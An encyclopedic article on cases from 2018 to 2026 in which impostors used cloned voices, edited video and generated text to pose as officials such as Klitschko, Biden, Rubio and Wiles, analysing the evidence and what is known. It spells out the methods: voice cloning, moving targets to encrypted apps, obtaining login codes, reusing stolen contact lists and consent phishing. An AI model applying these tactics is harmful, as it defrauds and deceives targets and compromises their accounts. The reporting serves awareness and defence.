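# AI voice and text impersonation of senior government officials

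## How the impersonation works, and the cases before April 2025

AI impersonation of senior government officials means contacting a target by text, telephone or video in the name of a minister, mayor, senator or head of state, and using artificial intelligence to make the false identity convincing. The impersonators have wanted money, account access, information, or embarrassing remarks they could publish. The FBI traces one run of messages in the names of US officials back to 2023. Other, separate incidents occurred in Europe and the United States between June 2022 and February 2025, though in some of them the use of AI is alleged but not proven.

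Impersonation of officials predates the AI tools now used for it. In 2018, according to Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, someone posing as a Latvian diplomat contacted the staff of US Senator Jeanne Shaheen, asked about American sanctions on Russia and tried to arrange a call with Latvia's foreign minister. With AI, an impostor can now imitate the voice, writing or appearance of the person they claim to be.

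### Cloned voices and generated text

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Developers first train a neural network on recordings of many speakers, from which it learns how written words correspond to sounds and how voices differ. A user then supplies a recording of one person, and the system converts the voice's distinctive features, such as pitch, timbre and accent, into a list of numbers. It uses these numbers to generate speech that resembles the person's voice from new text, including sentences the person has never spoken.

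The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice has fallen. In *Deepfakes* (2022), a podcast episode from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), the engineer Markus Ullmann still wanted as long a sample as possible, to train a ready-made system further on the voice being imitated. A month earlier, Amazon had shown an Alexa feature that imitated a voice from less than a minute of audio. Many later systems need only seconds. In experiments, listeners often mistake a good clone for the real speaker.

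Ullmann distinguished two kinds of system, text-to-speech and voice conversion. Text-to-speech turns typed words into the cloned voice. It suits recorded messages, which the impersonator can redo until they sound right and then leave as voicemail or attach to a chat. Voice conversion works on live speech. The impersonator talks into a microphone, and the software replaces the voice but keeps the words and timing. This allows a conversation, which a recording does not, but the software has only a fraction of a second to process the speech, and the impersonator cannot redo mistakes and has to know enough about the official's affairs to keep talking. Text-to-speech can now support a conversation too, since a language model can compose replies and a fast system can speak them.

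Besides cloning voices, impersonators can use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write fluently in a language they barely know, to imitate the style of an official's published letters and posts, or to tailor the same approach to hundreds of targets and keep up the correspondence afterwards. A short message written by a model looks much like one written by a person, so it is usually harder to check whether AI wrote a text message than whether it produced a voice, since a recording of the voice may survive.

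### Why officials are exposed

Anyone who wants to clone a senior politician's voice can find hours of clear recordings in speeches, hearings and interviews. A minister's request is hard to refuse and awkward to question, and secrecy and urgency seem natural coming from someone in high office. People also do much of their political business on personal phones and ordinary messaging apps, because different governments, parties and companies share no official system. A first message from an unfamiliar number is therefore not unusual.

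In 2022, the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, warned that members of parliament and their staff had received text messages from people posing as politicians from similar circles. The senders proposed a confidential talk and asked the target to move to Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram. There they tried to obtain an authentication code that would have let them set up an account in the target's name. This form of smishing (phishing by text message) needed little technical skill and, as far as the warning indicated, no AI.

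The invitation to a "secure" app can mislead because end-to-end encryption keeps messages private but does not verify who sent them. The sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, and neither the company that runs the app nor an eavesdropper on the network can read it. The encryption keys belong to accounts, though, and to open one a user only has to register a telephone number, type in a display name and add a photograph. The app does not check the name or photograph against an identity document, so a conversation with an impostor is as private as one with the real minister. Messages from an official's genuine account may also be fake after an account takeover, in which an impersonator gains control of the account, for instance by tricking the owner into sharing a login code.

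### The false Klitschko, June 2022

On 22 June 2022, Michael Ludwig, the mayor of Vienna, held a video call with a man who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Ludwig noticed nothing wrong, tweeted about the conversation and issued a press release. Two days later, the same figure called the mayors of Berlin and Madrid, Franziska Giffey and José Luis Martínez-Almeida. The mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, said he had recently had a similar call. Meyer (2022) reported in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* that the invitations to Budapest and Madrid came from an email address that imitated one at the Kyiv mayor's office.

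The caller's requests made Giffey suspicious. The caller asked to speak Russian through a German interpreter, though the real Klitschko lived in Hamburg for years and speaks fluent German. He talked about Ukrainian refugees cheating the German benefits system, asked for help sending men back to serve in the war, and then asked for help organising a Christopher Street Day parade (a gay pride march) in Kyiv. The conversation lasted about 15 minutes, according to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022), and Ukrainian officials later confirmed the caller was not Klitschko. The mayors broadly denied discussing anything confidential.

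Giffey said at once that she had spoken with a deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image that AI has generated or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Karácsony credited "professional deepfake technology". Within two days, the journalist Daniel Laufer cast doubt on this. He compared the five published stills from the Berlin call with an April interview with Klitschko on YouTube, and found that each one matched a frame of the interview, including the facial expression and background. There were also no signs of a deepfake around the moving head. Laufer suggested that the callers had cut up and reassembled the interview, and that viewers had blamed the rough joins on a poor connection. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science and media, agreed, and thought the talk of deepfakes served mainly to hide the fact that a clumsy trick had worked.

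Ullmann, who relied only on press reports, found Laufer's analysis convincing. He added that the interpreter would have hidden any mismatch between the lips and the words. The visual evidence points to edited footage. Ullmann could say little about the sound, so a cloned voice remains possible, but nobody has shown that one was used.

The identity of the callers is clearer. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022), and ISD's *Vovan and Lexus* (2022), a notice from a research institute on extremism and disinformation, identifies them by their stage names. Vladimir Kuznetsov ("Vovan") and Alexei Stolyarov ("Lexus") had been fooling politicians for years. They made most of the hoax calls to prominent people collected in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2024). In 2021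 they fooled politicians with an imitation of the Russian opposition figure Leonid Volkov. Many people mistook that for a deepfake too, but Stolyarov told The Verge that he had done it with "some brushes and some colors".

The pair's relation to the Russian state is unclear. In 2016 they denied any link to the intelligence services, but EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, treats their calls as part of the Kremlin's information operations. It cites their programmes on state-controlled television, their selectively edited recordings, which regularly benefit Moscow, and the state Order of Friendship they received in 2024. This is good evidence of official favour, but it does not establish that anyone ordered the calls to the mayors.

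Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow, warned on Twitter that someone was using a Washington phone number to make video calls with an AI-generated likeness of him. He called it "a new Russian weapon of war". AFP's *Russia calling?* includes his account that the figure appeared live, but offers only his word that it was AI-generated and that Russians were behind it.

### The Biden robocall, January 2024

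The robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice is the only early case documented at nearly every step, because investigators obtained the emails, payment and call records. The following account comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, fined the man responsible.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script in which President Biden urged Democrats in New Hampshire to skip the primary election of 23 January and "save your vote for the November election". He included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to catch listeners' attention. At 8.57 am on Saturday 20 January, he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician. The magician used online software from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, and sent back two versions at 10.13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work. On Sunday evening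 a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters.

Kramer wanted the calls to show a New Hampshire area code because people there would be more likely to answer. He searched campaign finance filings for someone connected with the effort to write in Biden's name on the ballot. The calls displayed the mobile number of the write-in committee's treasurer, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who knew nothing about them.

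That choice also exposed the fraud quickly. The first puzzled voter rang the treasurer at about 6.17 that evening, ten more calls had come in by eight, and on Monday morning the treasurer reported the matter to the state's attorney general. The White House confirmed the same day that Biden had not recorded the message. The magician went public a month later, on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. The evidence that AI was used is therefore stronger than in the Klitschko case. It includes the maker's own admission and emails, and the audio security company Pindrop separately traced the recording to ElevenLabs' text-to-speech system.

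The FCC set the fine at $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified and doubling the total because of the gravity of the conduct. The offence was falsifying the caller ID. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent to defraud, but the same law would have covered a spoofed call made by a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

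Kramer maintained that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary, according to the Associated Press's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges* (2025). In November 2025 a federal judge in a civil suit ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide. Kramer told reporters that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The rules on such calls may loosen. In September 2026 the FCC was taking comments on a petition from the advocacy group Club for Growth to allow political robocalls, including those with AI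 voices, to mobile phones without prior consent. Rouzer described the petition in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), written for a consumer group that opposes it.

### The false Kuleba, September 2024

In September 2024, the office of Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, received an email proposing a video meeting with Dmytro Kuleba, who had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister that month. In the Zoom call on 19 September, the man on the screen looked and sounded as Kuleba had at earlier meetings with Cardin, according to a notice by the Senate's security office quoted in The Guardian's *US senator targeted by deepfake caller posing as Ukrainian diplomat* (2024).

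The caller's questions seemed out of place. He pressed Cardin on whether he supported long-range missile strikes into Russian territory ("I need to know your answer") and raised politically charged points about the coming US election, which the security office read as an attempt to get the senator to comment on a candidate. Cardin ended the call and alerted the authorities. His statement, carried in Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024), described "a malign actor" posing as a known individual but did not name Kuleba or a culprit.

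State Department officials told Cardin that he had seen a deepfake, GZERO Media reported. Punchbowl News, which broke the story, said more cautiously that its sources believed the impersonator had probably used AI to recreate Kuleba's voice. The use of AI is plausible because the live likeness convinced someone who knew Kuleba, and nobody has produced a source video like the one that discredited the Klitschko story. But no examination of the call has been published, so the public has only the officials' judgement. The suspicion of Russia has even less support, since people briefed on the FBI's investigation inferred it from the questions, which would have suited a propagandist hoping for a clip of a powerful senator endorsing escalation.

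### The Crosetto calls, February 2025

In early February 2025 some of Italy's richest people received calls from people posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, members of his staff and a general. The callers asked for money to free Italian journalists who they falsely claimed had been kidnapped in the Middle East. The story was well timed, since Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala only the month before. The calls appeared to come from government offices in Rome, and the callers wanted the target to believe that the Bank of Italy would repay the money, according to Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*.

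Prosecutors in Milan listed the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada among those approached. ANSA's *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025) reports that four complainants had come forward by 10 February: the oil businessman Massimo Moratti, a former owner of Inter Milan; the Beretta family of gunmakers; the Aleotti family, which owns a pharmaceuticals group; and the Caprotti family, which owns the Esselunga supermarkets. Of the four, only Moratti had paid. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to an account in the Netherlands, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, and filed a complaint once he realised what had happened. "It all seemed real," he told *La Repubblica*. Prosecutors thought at first that others might have paid too, but two days later LaPresse (2025) described Moratti as the only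 confirmed victim.

By 12 February investigators had found and blocked the money. *L'Unione Sarda* called it "recovered", but Crosetto and Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025) described it as frozen, which keeps it from the suspects but does not yet return it to the victim. Two people were under investigation by the next day. Investigative sources cited in ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) said that one had a serious criminal record and that the gang had asked Moratti for another million.

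Crosetto said that the callers had falsified his voice, and Italian officials and the press assumed they had used AI. Euronews (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the targets had heard a recording or an impersonator using live voice conversion. The payment and the freeze are much better established than the technique used to imitate his voice.

### Medium, motive and skill

The impersonators in these cases used video, then a recorded call, then video again, and then the telephone. Over that time, cloning a voice came to require much less skill. In 2022 Ullmann thought that a group with time and resources could match what his own team did with public tools, and he recalled how monotonous the output had been about a year earlier. Eighteen months later a magician cloned a president's voice in a morning. Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, listed what was needed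 as an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. The rest of the work got no easier, since someone still had to find the treasurer's number, know that Cardin and Kuleba were acquainted, or play the general. In the Klitschko case, Ullmann thought that whether the fake was a deepfake mattered less than the mayor's office's failure to check the invitation through a second channel.

Motive changed more than either, and it affects what anyone can find out afterwards. Vovan and Lexus wanted an audience, so they took credit. Kramer, once exposed, presented himself as a reformer and explained his methods to investigators at length. An impersonator who wants a bank transfer or a login code has no reason to come forward, so investigators are left with the target's memory of a voice and whatever records the phone kept.

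## The messages sent in the names of US officials in 2025

On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned the public that people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials in federal or state government, or people those officials knew. The impersonators built rapport and then tried to get into the target's personal accounts. Sometimes they sent a link and said it would move the conversation to another messaging platform.

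The FBI did not say where the links led in this campaign, but it said that in such schemes the link usually opens a site the impersonator controls, which captures the user name and password the target enters, or the impersonator delivers malware through the new platform. Tracing the sender's number seldom helps, because impersonators typically use software to generate numbers that belong to no particular phone or subscriber. The FBI advised people to find a number for the supposed sender independently and call it, and never to share a login code.

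CyberScoop's *FBI warns of fake texts, deepfake calls impersonating senior U.S. officials* pointed out that the warning contained few details. The FBI did not name the impersonated officials, count the targets or say whether anyone had lost control of an account. It stated as fact that AI had generated the voices, but it released no recording and did not explain how it knew. It called the voice messages "vishing" (phishing by voice), but the term does not establish that AI was used, since the FBI defines vishing as voice messages that "may incorporate AI-generated voices".

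### The false Susie Wiles

Two weeks later, on 29 May, The Wall Street Journal reported a case that fitted the warning. According to unnamed people familiar with the messages, senators, governors, top business executives and other well-known people had recently received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. An unnamed White House official confirmed the next day that the government was investigating, according to the Associated Press' *US government is investigating messages impersonating Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles*.

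Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts in her personal phone, not her government one, according to Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles*, which summarizes the Journal's story. Trump told reporters, "They breached the phone", but the Associated Press noted that it was unclear how anyone had got in. Phones commonly copy their contacts to online accounts and other devices, so a thief may not have needed the phone. The false messages did not come from Wiles's number, which suggests that the impersonator had a stolen contact list but did not control her phone.

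Some people who took the calls heard a voice like Wiles's, and the Journal's sources said that government officials believed the impersonator had used AI to imitate her. That resemblance and the secondhand report of officials' beliefs are the only public evidence of a voice clone. A clone is likely, given how easy they had become to make, but the caller could have been a human mimic.

At first, some of the targets thought the texts were genuine White House requests. The impersonator asked one legislator for a list of people Trump could pardon. Others grew suspicious when the impersonator asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer and, in one case, asked for a cash transfer. The grammar was often broken and the tone more formal than hers, according to the Journal's report, as quoted in Mediaite's *Someone Is Reportedly Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff*. The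 broken grammar is weak evidence that a language model did not write the texts, since such models rarely make such mistakes.

According to the Journal's sources, FBI officials told the White House that they did not believe a foreign nation was involved. The FBI has not confirmed this publicly. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, thought the impersonators were after money and not particularly sophisticated. The cash request supports a financial motive, but the questions about Trump and the list of pardons fit it less well and could equally have come from someone collecting information. The Journal reported that investigators were still trying to work out the goal.

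In mid-June more than 140 Senate staff members attended an FBI briefing on phone security. Senator Ron Wyden then complained to the FBI's director that the advice (avoid suspicious links and public wifi, restart the phone regularly) was too basic, and urged the bureau to recommend the anti-spyware settings built into Apple and Android phones. Those settings could help if spyware was used to take Wiles's contacts, which nobody has established, but they would not stop a senator from believing a text from someone posing as Wiles.

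The investigation has produced no publicly known result. In August 2026, someone used Wiles's name again in texts to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In its report on those texts, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said only that federal officials had been investigating the earlier impersonation the year before.

### The false Marco Rubio on Signal

The best-documented case of 2025 was the impersonation of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. On 3 July the State Department sent a cable about it to all US embassies and consulates. The Washington Post had a copy within days, and Hudson and Natanson gave the first account in *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. CBS News, the Associated Press and Reuters also saw the cable, and their quotations from it agree.

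In mid-June an "unknown actor" created an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The name looked like an official email address, but it was not Rubio's address. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted an NBC News report that it was not a working address.

The impersonator contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text message inviting them to talk there. The department did not name the five or reveal what the messages contained. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) calls the member of Congress a senator, which is more specific than the cable but consistent with it.

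The department wrote that the impersonator "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals" to gain "access to information or accounts". The department inferred this motive. No published message contains a request for a password, a document or anything beyond the invitation to Signal.

The department also described both the voice messages and the texts as AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hudson and Natanson that imitating the voice would have required only 15 to 20 seconds of Rubio speaking, an online service, a click on a button claiming permission to use the voice, and a typed script. He said voicemail suited the purpose because "it's not interactive". The claim about the texts is harder to assess, and the department has not explained how it concluded that a language model wrote them.

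A Signal message from Rubio would not have seemed strange to a foreign minister, because news reports had already revealed that members of the American cabinet used the app. In March, the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which Rubio and other senior officials discussed plans for strikes in Yemen.

Rubio said on 10 July that he generally dealt with his counterparts through official channels to avoid this kind of trick. Psaledakis reports in *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators* that, within days of his taking office in January, foreign ministers had called the State Department "asking if I had just texted them". Someone may therefore have been using his name five months before the Signal account existed. The ministers' calls were a separate-channel check, which confirms a sender's identity through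 a contact already known to be genuine.

### Whether the false Rubio fooled anyone

An unnamed official told Lee that the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Hudson and Natanson reported that it was unclear whether any of the five had responded. At a briefing on 8 July, the State Department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, declined to say whether the impostor had gained any access, whether she could assure the public that there had been no damage, or who had discovered the impersonation (Rev, *State Department Press Briefing for 7/08/25*, 2025). Two days later, Goldman wrote in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease* (2025) that there was no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone.

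These accounts are compatible. The attempt probably failed, but the only person to say so spoke anonymously for a department that had reason to play down the incident.

Opinions also differed on the quality of the fake. Goldman described AI voice scams as "alarmingly convincing", and Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told her that the attempt had not failed because it was poorly made. Cunningham thought it had failed to reach a busy person at a moment when their guard was down. The unnamed official's description of it as "not very sophisticated" does not necessarily contradict Cunningham, because a clone can sound just like Rubio and still take only a few minutes to make with a commercial service. Outsiders cannot judge how good this one was without hearing the voicemails.

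In the cable, the department told its posts that there was "no direct cyber threat to the department from this campaign". But if someone the impersonator had contacted lost control of an account, information that American diplomats had shared with that person could be exposed. The department therefore suggested that embassies warn their outside contacts about false accounts. Staff were to report any attempts to the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, and people outside the department could report them to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

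### A second, separate campaign

The same cable linked a Russian actor to a separate campaign from the Rubio impersonation. The department was tracking "two distinct campaigns", according to the cable as quoted by Hansler in *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*. The other campaign had begun in April and used email. A "Russia-linked cyber actor" posed as an invented State Department official and wrote to the personal Gmail accounts of think-tank scholars, journalists, former officials, and activists and dissidents based in Eastern Europe. The messages invited them to a meeting and tried to persuade them to link an outside application to their Gmail, which would have given the sender lasting access to their mail.

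The sender knew the State Department's naming conventions and internal documents, and copied its logos. Researchers at Google and at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates hacking of civil society, had already documented what appears to be the same operation. When the hackers approached Keir Giles, an expert on Russian influence operations, they used four apparently fake state.gov addresses to make the correspondence look official. Citizen Lab believed the hackers knew that the department's mail server accepts messages to addresses that do not exist, so no error notice would reveal that the addresses were fake.

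Companies working with the department attributed the Gmail campaign to an actor associated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), according to *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Neither the cable nor US officials identified a suspect behind the fake Rubio account. CBS News described the two campaigns as unrelated in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

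The department compared the Rubio impersonation to earlier impersonations of senior officials that the FBI had investigated. These probably included the Wiles case, which had become public weeks before. But similar methods do not show that the same people were responsible, and these methods were simple enough for different groups to devise independently.

### The December notice and the sequence of steps

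On 19 December the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) moved the start of the activity from April 2025 back to at least 2023. The FBI now listed members of Congress, cabinet and White House officials, and senior figures in state government among those impersonated, and officials' relatives and personal acquaintances among the targets. CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* noted that the new date places the first messages under the Biden administration, and that the FBI did not say how many people or groups were behind them. The bureau calls the activity a campaign, but several unconnected groups may have been using the same method.

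The notice also gave the fullest public description of that method, which usually begins with an ordinary text message. The FBI published an example, with the names blacked out, in which the sender proposes to "schedule a Signal call" and gives a number for it. The impersonator then briefly discusses a subject the target knows well and almost immediately asks to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram, claiming the matter is sensitive. On these apps, the impersonator can display an official's name and photograph instead of just an unfamiliar number.

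The impersonator then tries to keep the target interested, and may bring up current events or negotiations over trade and security policy. Some messages may offer a meeting with the president or mention that the target is being considered for a company's board of directors. These offers flatter the target, and someone who expects to meet the president or join a board will not be surprised when the impersonator next asks for a copy of their passport.

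The FBI listed four kinds of request:

- an authentication code, which lets the impersonator sync a device with the target's contact list
- personal information and copies of documents such as a passport
- a wire transfer to a bank abroad
- an introduction to someone the target knows

When someone tries to log in to an account or connect a new device to it, many services send the owner a short code to confirm that the request is genuine. An impersonator can start that process and then ask the target for the code under some pretext. A target who shares it gives the impersonator's device access to the account without revealing a password. In 2022, the BSI warned German members of parliament about much the same trick.

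A stolen contact list gives the impersonator private numbers for the next targets and shows who knows whom, and so whose name to use. In a footnote quoted by CyberScoop, the FBI said that the impersonators then send another round of messages, "this time impersonating the last victim or another notable figure" the new target might expect to hear from. If a governor's former adviser gives up a code, for example, the impersonator can write to the governor as the adviser, or to the adviser's other contacts as the governor. If the governor falls for it, the next list will contain senators and cabinet members. An impersonator can get a similar advantage without stealing a list if a target introduces them to someone else, because the target is then vouching for them.

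This is why relatives and acquaintances are worth approaching even if they hold no secrets. It would also explain how someone with Wiles's contacts could reach so many senators and executives on their private phones. But the authorities have never said how the thief got her contacts, or where the Rubio impersonator found the numbers of three foreign ministers.

### What was never published

Neither the FBI nor the State Department has released any of the voice messages. An outside company used a recording of the Biden robocall to identify the software that produced the voice, but nobody outside the investigations has been able to do the same for the Wiles and Rubio impersonations. The claim that AI produced those voices therefore relies on statements from officials and the people who heard them.

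The number of victims is also unknown. The FBI received 32,500 complaints of government impersonation in 2025, up from 17,300 in 2024, with losses of roughly $800 million, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. Those figures cover every scam in which someone claimed to be a government official or agency, many of them run from overseas call centres. They don't show how many people received messages in the name of a cabinet member, or how many of those people lost an account or money.

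No arrest over the Wiles or Rubio messages has become public, and no government has publicly blamed a person, group or state for them. Impersonation of officials on messaging apps continued, with new techniques. In September 2026, the FBI warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* that since late 2025 impersonators had been sending prominent people links to a genuine permission screen. Anyone who pressed "approve" gave the sender's application access to their account, and changing the password afterwards did not revoke that access. The FBI attributed these messages only to "malicious cyber actors".

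## The cases of 2026 and the diplomatic and security risks

### The false Susie Wiles and the British prime minister

On 17 August 2026, Politico reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged messages with someone posing as Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Four unnamed officials told Politico that Burnham believed he was writing to Wiles until he became suspicious and cut off contact, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). A White House official confirmed the exchange to NOTUS the same day (*UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*).

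Nobody has published the messages or their dates. At least some of them came after Burnham took office on 20 July, according to Mediaite's *UK Prime Minister Duped Into Messaging Someone Pretending to be Susie Wiles*. One person briefed on the exchange told Politico that it was a "few messages" and that they were "of no significance". A British government official described the exchange similarly in The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff*, and said Burnham had reported it to the security authorities. Downing Street declined to comment.

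The people who called the messages insignificant had an interest in playing them down. The British embassy in Washington was concerned enough to raise the incident with the White House. But it would have had good reason to do so even if Burnham had written only pleasantries, because someone was using Wiles's name to approach foreign leaders.

No source shows that AI played any part. The reports mention AI only in connection with the impersonations of 2025. The contact was by text only, and either a person or a language model could have written the messages.

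The White House said the incident "had nothing to do with the Chief of Staff's devices being hacked". NOTUS took this to mean that it was unrelated to the theft of Wiles's contacts the year before. The denial does not explain how the impersonator got a number for Burnham. Ronald (2026) wrote in *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages with someone* that attempts to phish Wiles's associates had continued in recent months.

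### The Mexican arrests

On 8 October Mexico's security ministry and the prosecutor's office of the State of Mexico, which borders the capital, announced the arrest of five people accused of using AI for extortion. The alleged leader is Luis Miranda Contreras, who was treasurer of the state of Michoacán in 2012 and 2013. The other four are his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard. On 6 October a judge had ordered criminal proceedings against all five and placed them in pre-trial detention, according to Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026). This is an early stage of the case and does not decide guilt.

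News reports disagreed about who the victims were. *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), an AFP story in the Jamaica Observer, reported that Miranda was accused of extorting judges, governors and employees of the presidency by cloning their voices, but according to the authorities, those were the people the group impersonated. Eje Central's *Se hacían pasar por ministros y gobernadores con ayuda de IA* (2026) follows the authorities' account, in which the group allegedly posed as Supreme Court justices, governors, mayors and other officials to extort politicians, public servants and business people. The confusion is understandable because the alleged targets also included officials.

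*Luis Miranda usaba IA para suplantar a Olga Sánchez Cordero y extorsionar* (Grande, 2026) names four of the people impersonated: Olga Sánchez Cordero, a retired Supreme Court justice; Lázaro Cárdenas Batel, who heads the president's office; Horacio Duarte, the second-ranking official in the State of Mexico's government; and Ariadna Montiel, the president of Morena, the governing party.

According to the prosecutors, the scheme had two stages. First, a caller posing as a senior official's private secretary tried to win the target's trust and collect personal and professional details. Then the supposed official called or wrote to ask for money for political operations, or for help in speeding up a payment, giving someone a job or hiring a contractor. Miranda had allegedly obtained the phone numbers and learned who reported to whom during years in government.

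The prosecutors describe a use of cloned voices that does not appear in the earlier cases. The group could allegedly invent conversations between two officials and send them to the target as text or voice messages. A target who seems to be overhearing a justice and a governor discuss his contract has less reason to test either voice, because neither is asking him for anything. The impersonators also avoid a live conversation, in which they could make mistakes.

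It is unclear how much the scheme depended on AI. The authorities date the group's activity to at least 2021, when convincing clones were much harder to make, and they have not said when the cloning began. For years the group may have relied on a human caller who knew the right names. Investigators seized the suspects' phones and SIM cards, whereas nobody has produced any suspect's equipment in the Wiles or Rubio cases. They tied at least 19 devices to the calls and messages, and matched some of them to numbers connected with victims. If the devices also hold the fabricated conversations, a court may be able to establish how the group made them.

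The authorities say the group obtained "substantial" sums but give no total. Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) reports that the group sometimes used threats, which helps explain why the charge is extortion when most of the conduct described is closer to fraud. The group usually wanted cash, and when a payment had to go through a bank, it is said to have used the architecture firm of Miranda's daughter. Mexican banks had allegedly flagged Miranda for earlier offences.

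### A staged meeting in Singapore and a warning to American voters

The costliest single deception among these 2026 cases began with a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the secretary to Singapore's cabinet, who invited a man to a private Zoom meeting. There he saw what appeared to be the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, with the president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, a cabinet minister and several foreign dignitaries, discussing funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. The fake Wong thanked him for attending, and a fake lawyer then took over. The man lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), according to *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026).

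Beltran describes the figures on the screen as AI-generated but cites no technical examination. They could instead have been edited footage, which the Klitschko calls probably used, though it would be hard to find real footage of so many leaders that could pass for one meeting about the Strait of Hormuz. The format also made the fake easier to sustain, because a guest at a meeting of heads of government mostly listens. The impersonators could have prepared nearly all of it beforehand and left the only real negotiation to the lawyer, whose face and voice the victim had no way of knowing.

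In mid-October, about three weeks before the US midterm elections, the FBI warned of cruder impersonation scams aimed at ordinary voters. Scammers were using AI to imitate candidates, campaigns and government bodies in voice, images and messages, according to *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026). The scammers asked for donations or sold merchandise that never arrived. Some promised a guaranteed return from a "candidate campaign pool" that would supposedly pay out if the candidate won, and encouraged victims to recruit others. Another message told people they were not registered to vote and linked to a false registration page that collected their personal details.

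The notice updated a 2024 version and described types of fraud, but it did not name any candidate whose voice had been cloned or count the victims. Many of the candidates were not senior officials. For those who were, the warning meant that a stranger could now use a clone of their voice to deceive thousands of people who had never met them and had no number to call to check.

### Disclosing a government's position

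An impersonator can learn something useful from a conversation even if nobody reveals a secret. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with a man he took for the prime minister of Armenia. They discussed Vladimir Putin and the poisoning in Salisbury of Sergei Skripal, a Russian double agent, and the audio later became public. In 2024 David Cameron, a later foreign secretary, had a video call and exchanged several texts with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. The New York Times story on Burnham describes both hoaxes but does not mention AI in either.

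A foreign minister's remarks to a friendly leader show which arguments the minister finds persuasive and how far the government might go. The Kuleba impersonator sought this kind of information by asking Senator Cardin about missile strikes. If a prankster publishes a recording of such a call, the government is embarrassed but knows what the caller heard. An intelligence service would keep the recording secret, so the government might never learn what was disclosed.

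Burnham's case is less worrying in this respect because a text exchange leaves the target with a complete copy. British officials can see everything he wrote, though they may not know who read it. The impersonator would have learned from even a trivial reply that the number was right and that the prime minister used it to answer messages from the White House.

### Stolen accounts and the contacts in them

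A stolen account can expose many people besides its owner. According to a senior White House official whom Ronald cites, whoever impersonated Wiles in 2025 contacted only prominent people on her contact list, which is why Wiles believed someone had taken the list.

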